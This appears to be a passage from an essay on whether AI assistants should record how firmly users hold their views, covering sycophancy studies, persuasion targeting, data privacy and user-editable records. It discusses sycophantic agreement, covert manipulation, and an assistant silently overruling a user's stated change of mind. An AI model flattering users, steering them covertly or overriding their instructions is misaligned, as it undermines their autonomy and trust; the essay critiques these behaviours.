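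For the rewording method, Dubois and colleagues told the model to write its question without pronouns, so "I think I should give up meat, but I dread the cooking" might become "Should people give up meat?" That question leaves out everything that makes Ben's case different from Ana's. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly change what a user meant, and suggest exceptions for people who want reassurance.

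Tolety, Mika and colleagues ask in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* whether agreeing with a harmless view is sycophantic when no true answer exists. It seems not to be if the assistant agrees because the view fits what the user wants. To judge whether it fits, the assistant has to know what the user wants and whether the user is likely to keep wanting it.

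Training a model to resist its users can also make it worse at learning from them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted that it was wrong. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B then gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when it saw good evidence. Three of the models had this problem on three of the four sets of questions, and the fourth did not become more resistant. Training the models both to resist insistence and to respond to evidence reduced the conflict but did not eliminate it.

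Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this side effect in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that it still responded to evidence when it followed their procedure. So the conflict may not arise with every method, but it isn't confined to training. Ma and colleagues also found it when they adjusted the models' internal activity without retraining them.

An assistant could combine the two approaches. When Ana says that the body absorbs iron from lentils as well as it does from meat, a copy of the model without her user record could check the claim. The assistant would then use the record only for decisions that depend on her, such as what to put in next week's meal plan. The objection is right about the iron claim, and an assistant that checked such claims without the record would need to store less about Ana.

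### A list of weak attitudes is a list of targets

A record of attitude strength shows which of a person's views are likely to change if challenged. This would be useful to anyone who wants to change people's minds, which may include the company that owns the record. A more accurate record is more dangerous because it would be more useful for this purpose.

The danger of modelling a user's attitude strength depends partly on how much knowing the person helps a persuader. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each person's position and reasons, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used the information to pick the most promising of several replies. The second and third methods also used details such as age and party. On average, personalization moved people only 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale, and no method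 added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times the average effect of personalization.

Other studies have found larger effects. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, describe a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's personality or politics. People found these messages considerably more persuasive than general ones, and the tailored messages had more effect on how much people were willing to pay or donate. The results may differ because Hackenburg and colleagues' models could adapt to a person during the conversation anyway, whereas a single message has to fit from the start. For some of their measures, Matz and colleagues also asked people how persuasive a message seemed rather than testing whether it changed their minds.

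Neither result settles the objection, because both concern how to word a message for a given person. A list of weak attitudes would also help a persuader choose whom to approach and about what. Suppose 500 of a company's 1,000 users hold a view weakly and would move 15 points after a conversation, while the other 500 hold it firmly and would move 5. If the company raises the subject with 500 users at random, they move 10 points on average, but if it picks the 500 with weak attitudes, the same message moves them 15, which is 50% more. These numbers are invented, but the experiments on tailoring wouldn't detect this advantage however large it was.

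Deleting the weak attitudes would not make the record safe either. Petty, Siev and Briñol report that some persuasion techniques might work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones, contrary to what researchers had assumed. A persuader could then use both Ana's record and Chloe's.

The best reply is that an assistant needs the same information to be careful. If it knows that Chloe made up her view on the spot, it can give her both sides and keep its own opinion out of the conversation. Otherwise, it may talk her into something by accident. The company could therefore let the assistant use attitude strength as a reason to wait, ask or say less, but never to choose what to argue for or when.

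Outsiders could test whether an assistant keeps to this rule. They could invent two users whose records differ only in how certain each user is, ask the assistant to recommend the same product to both, and see whether it presses the unsure one harder. They would find it harder to test whether the company uses the records for other purposes, such as deciding who sees an advertisement.

### Such records are intimate

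People will often state a position in public but tell only a friend about their doubts and mixed feelings. Dana's record, for example, might show that she loves her niece and is torn about leaving her the house. Her niece could be hurt to learn that Dana is torn, even if Dana never changes her will. Ben's dread of cooking is less sensitive, since few people would mind a stranger learning that about them.

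Assistants with a memory may also draw out more of this information. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's had no information about the person. All three groups said their conversations became deeper and more intimate over the week, but the groups with personalized chatbots did not report a greater change than the third group.

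Akbulut and colleagues also counted personal disclosures in the messages themselves, with slightly different results. The count rose by about 0.16 per session without personalization and by 0.25 with memory. Over the whole study, people whose chatbot had a memory averaged 3.3 disclosures per session, compared with 3.0 for people whose chatbot had no information about them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the effect is real, people may be telling an assistant more without noticing. The personalized groups didn't report reliably more regret about what they had shared, but they had shared it with a research team for only five days, and people might feel differently after years of sharing with a company.

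A user can't be sure who will own the record later. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the attorneys general's objection the following month. In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would move to the buyer with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who had confided in a companion under Character.AI's terms would then have to trust the buyer with their data.

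In that dispute, the chats themselves were for sale. This weakens the objection to storing attitude strength in particular, because a buyer could use a language model to estimate from the chats how firmly each user holds each view. Leaving strength out of the record protects users much less than deleting old conversations does. Still, a finished record is easier to misuse than the chats. Someone could search it in seconds for everyone who is unsure about their marriage, or print one person's entry for a divorce lawyer.

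So an assistant should keep estimates of attitude strength for as few topics, and for as short a time, as it can. It could estimate Ben's mixed feelings when he is about to pay for a year of deliveries, and delete the estimate once he has decided. For Dana's marriage or her will, it could store nothing unless she asked it to. An assistant that doesn't keep its evidence can't compare this month's answer with last year's, so it will be bad at judging whether Dana has changed her mind. On such topics, that is probably better than storing the evidence.

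### Asking can change the answer

To learn how certain Ben is, an assistant usually has to ask him. But stating a view repeatedly can make it clearer and more extreme, and explaining the reasons for a view can shift it. An assistant that asked often would therefore record attitudes it had helped to form. It would also have influenced Ben, which the record was meant to help it avoid.

This is a good reason to ask rarely, but an assistant that never asks also influences people. If it assumes that Ben wants to give up meat and fills his basket with lentils every week, it may change his habits more than a question would. It is also more likely to be wrong about what he wants than if it had asked.

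The assistant can often ask about the decision instead of the attitude. Before ordering Ben's deliveries, it can ask him, "Do you want to be able to cancel after a month?" and learn most of what it needs to know from his answer. He doesn't have to go over his reasons for giving up meat or rate his certainty, so the question should have less effect on what he thinks.

A company could also measure how much its questions change users' attitudes. It could ask a random half of a group of users how certain they are about some topic, and not ask the rest. A month later it would ask everyone the same neutral question. It should compare how far people in each group are from the midpoint of the scale, as well as each group's average position, because if asking makes people more extreme, those in favour will move up and those against will move down, and the average may not change.

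Asking Ben what puts him off might make him feel more torn, but he would have had to face his dread of cooking at some point, and it is cheaper to do so before he pays.

### The assistant has no business doubting a change of mind

Ana says that she has changed her mind, and she knows what she thinks better than any software does. An assistant that keeps her at 67 when she has just said 40 is correcting her about her own attitude. Even if its estimate turns out to be accurate, it is condescending to treat her change of mind as a passing whim.

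Ana is the authority on what she wants now, but she is a less reliable judge of what she will want in the spring or whether the assistant influenced her. Most people in the 2026 autocomplete experiments denied an influence that the researchers could measure. It makes sense to use the 67 to forecast decisions she hasn't yet made, but presumptuous to use it to judge whether she means what she says.

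The objection is right, though, about an assistant that doubts Ana without telling her. If she says 40 and the assistant keeps next week's plan meatless without explaining why, it has overruled her. It could instead tell her that it hasn't changed the plan because she said 40 just after it had argued for eating meat, and ask whether she wants the plan changed. If she says yes, it should change the plan that day.

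The assistant also has to be equally cautious about changes in either direction. Suppose it waits a month before accepting that Ana has gone back to meat, but accepts at once that another user has given it up after the same kind of conversation. Its caution would then steer people towards the diet it favours. A developer could check for this by reversing the positions in a set of test conversations and seeing whether the delays stay the same.

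In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An assistant could follow these principles and still keep a record of Ana's attitude, as long as her instructions outweighed it.

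OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, so it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. The passage is about society's good, not the user's, but the same reasoning counts against an assistant that keeps Ana off meat for her own good.

Versions of the Spec from 2025 also ruled out using the models for manipulation and told the assistant to push back politely at times. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, similarly asks Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest, and it counts a deliberately vague answer given to placate someone as a failure of honesty. It also tells Claude not to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, and treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable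 disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Discounting Ana's change of mind would probably fail that test unless the assistant told her about it.

The companies differ more in how they expect a model to apply such principles. OpenAI relies on a chain of command that ranks the instructions of the company, developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but says clear rules make sense where mistakes are severe or where, without firm commitments, people would have an incentive to manipulate the model. Targeting people's weak attitudes to persuade them looks like such a case, because advertisers would always have a reason to argue for another exception. A flat ban would therefore be safer than asking the assistant to judge each request.

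None of these principles covers how much weight to give a statement that the assistant helped to produce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but criticizes many of its new examples because their answers are too obvious to help a model with difficult cases. Ana's 40 would make a better example, because a model may be benefiting from its own influence if it takes her at her word and ignoring her if it doesn't.

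### A record that users can see and correct

Several of these objections are less serious if users can read and change the record. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting people easily find and remove what they have shared. Tolety and colleagues argue that users should be able to see what a system is personalizing. They also ask how much control users should have over their profile.

A table of estimates from 0 to 6 would not give Ana much control, because few people could say whether their certainty is a 4 or a 5. She could do more with an entry such as "On 3 May, after I gave you three arguments for eating meat, you said you were leaning towards it. I haven't changed your meal plan." She might answer that she had made up her mind the week before and only mentioned it that day. This would correct the assistant's record of where her attitude came from, an error that a rating would not have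 shown her.

Reading the record could change what people think. If Ana reads "You care deeply about animals", she might feel clearer about her view whether or not the entry is true, as participants did after feedback from a computer in Blankenship and colleagues' experiments. An entry such as "You mentioned animals twice in March" leaves her to decide what that means.

People may also edit a record to describe the person they would like to be. Ben might be embarrassed that he dreads cooking and delete the entry that says so. The assistant should let him, even though its meal plans may get worse. If he is later about to spend £500 on deliveries, it can ask him again whether anything puts him off.

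A deleted entry also has to stay deleted. If Ben deletes the entry about cooking, an assistant that compiles its summaries from old chats could reread his complaints that night and put the entry back. To prevent this, it would have to delete the messages as well or keep a note that he doesn't want the subject recorded. Such a note reveals a little of what he was trying to remove, so he should be able to choose between the two.

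Most users will probably never open the record, so the assistant should mention an entry when it is about to rely on it. For example, it could note above next week's meals that it left out meat because of what Ana said in March. She can then correct the entry by asking for meals with meat.
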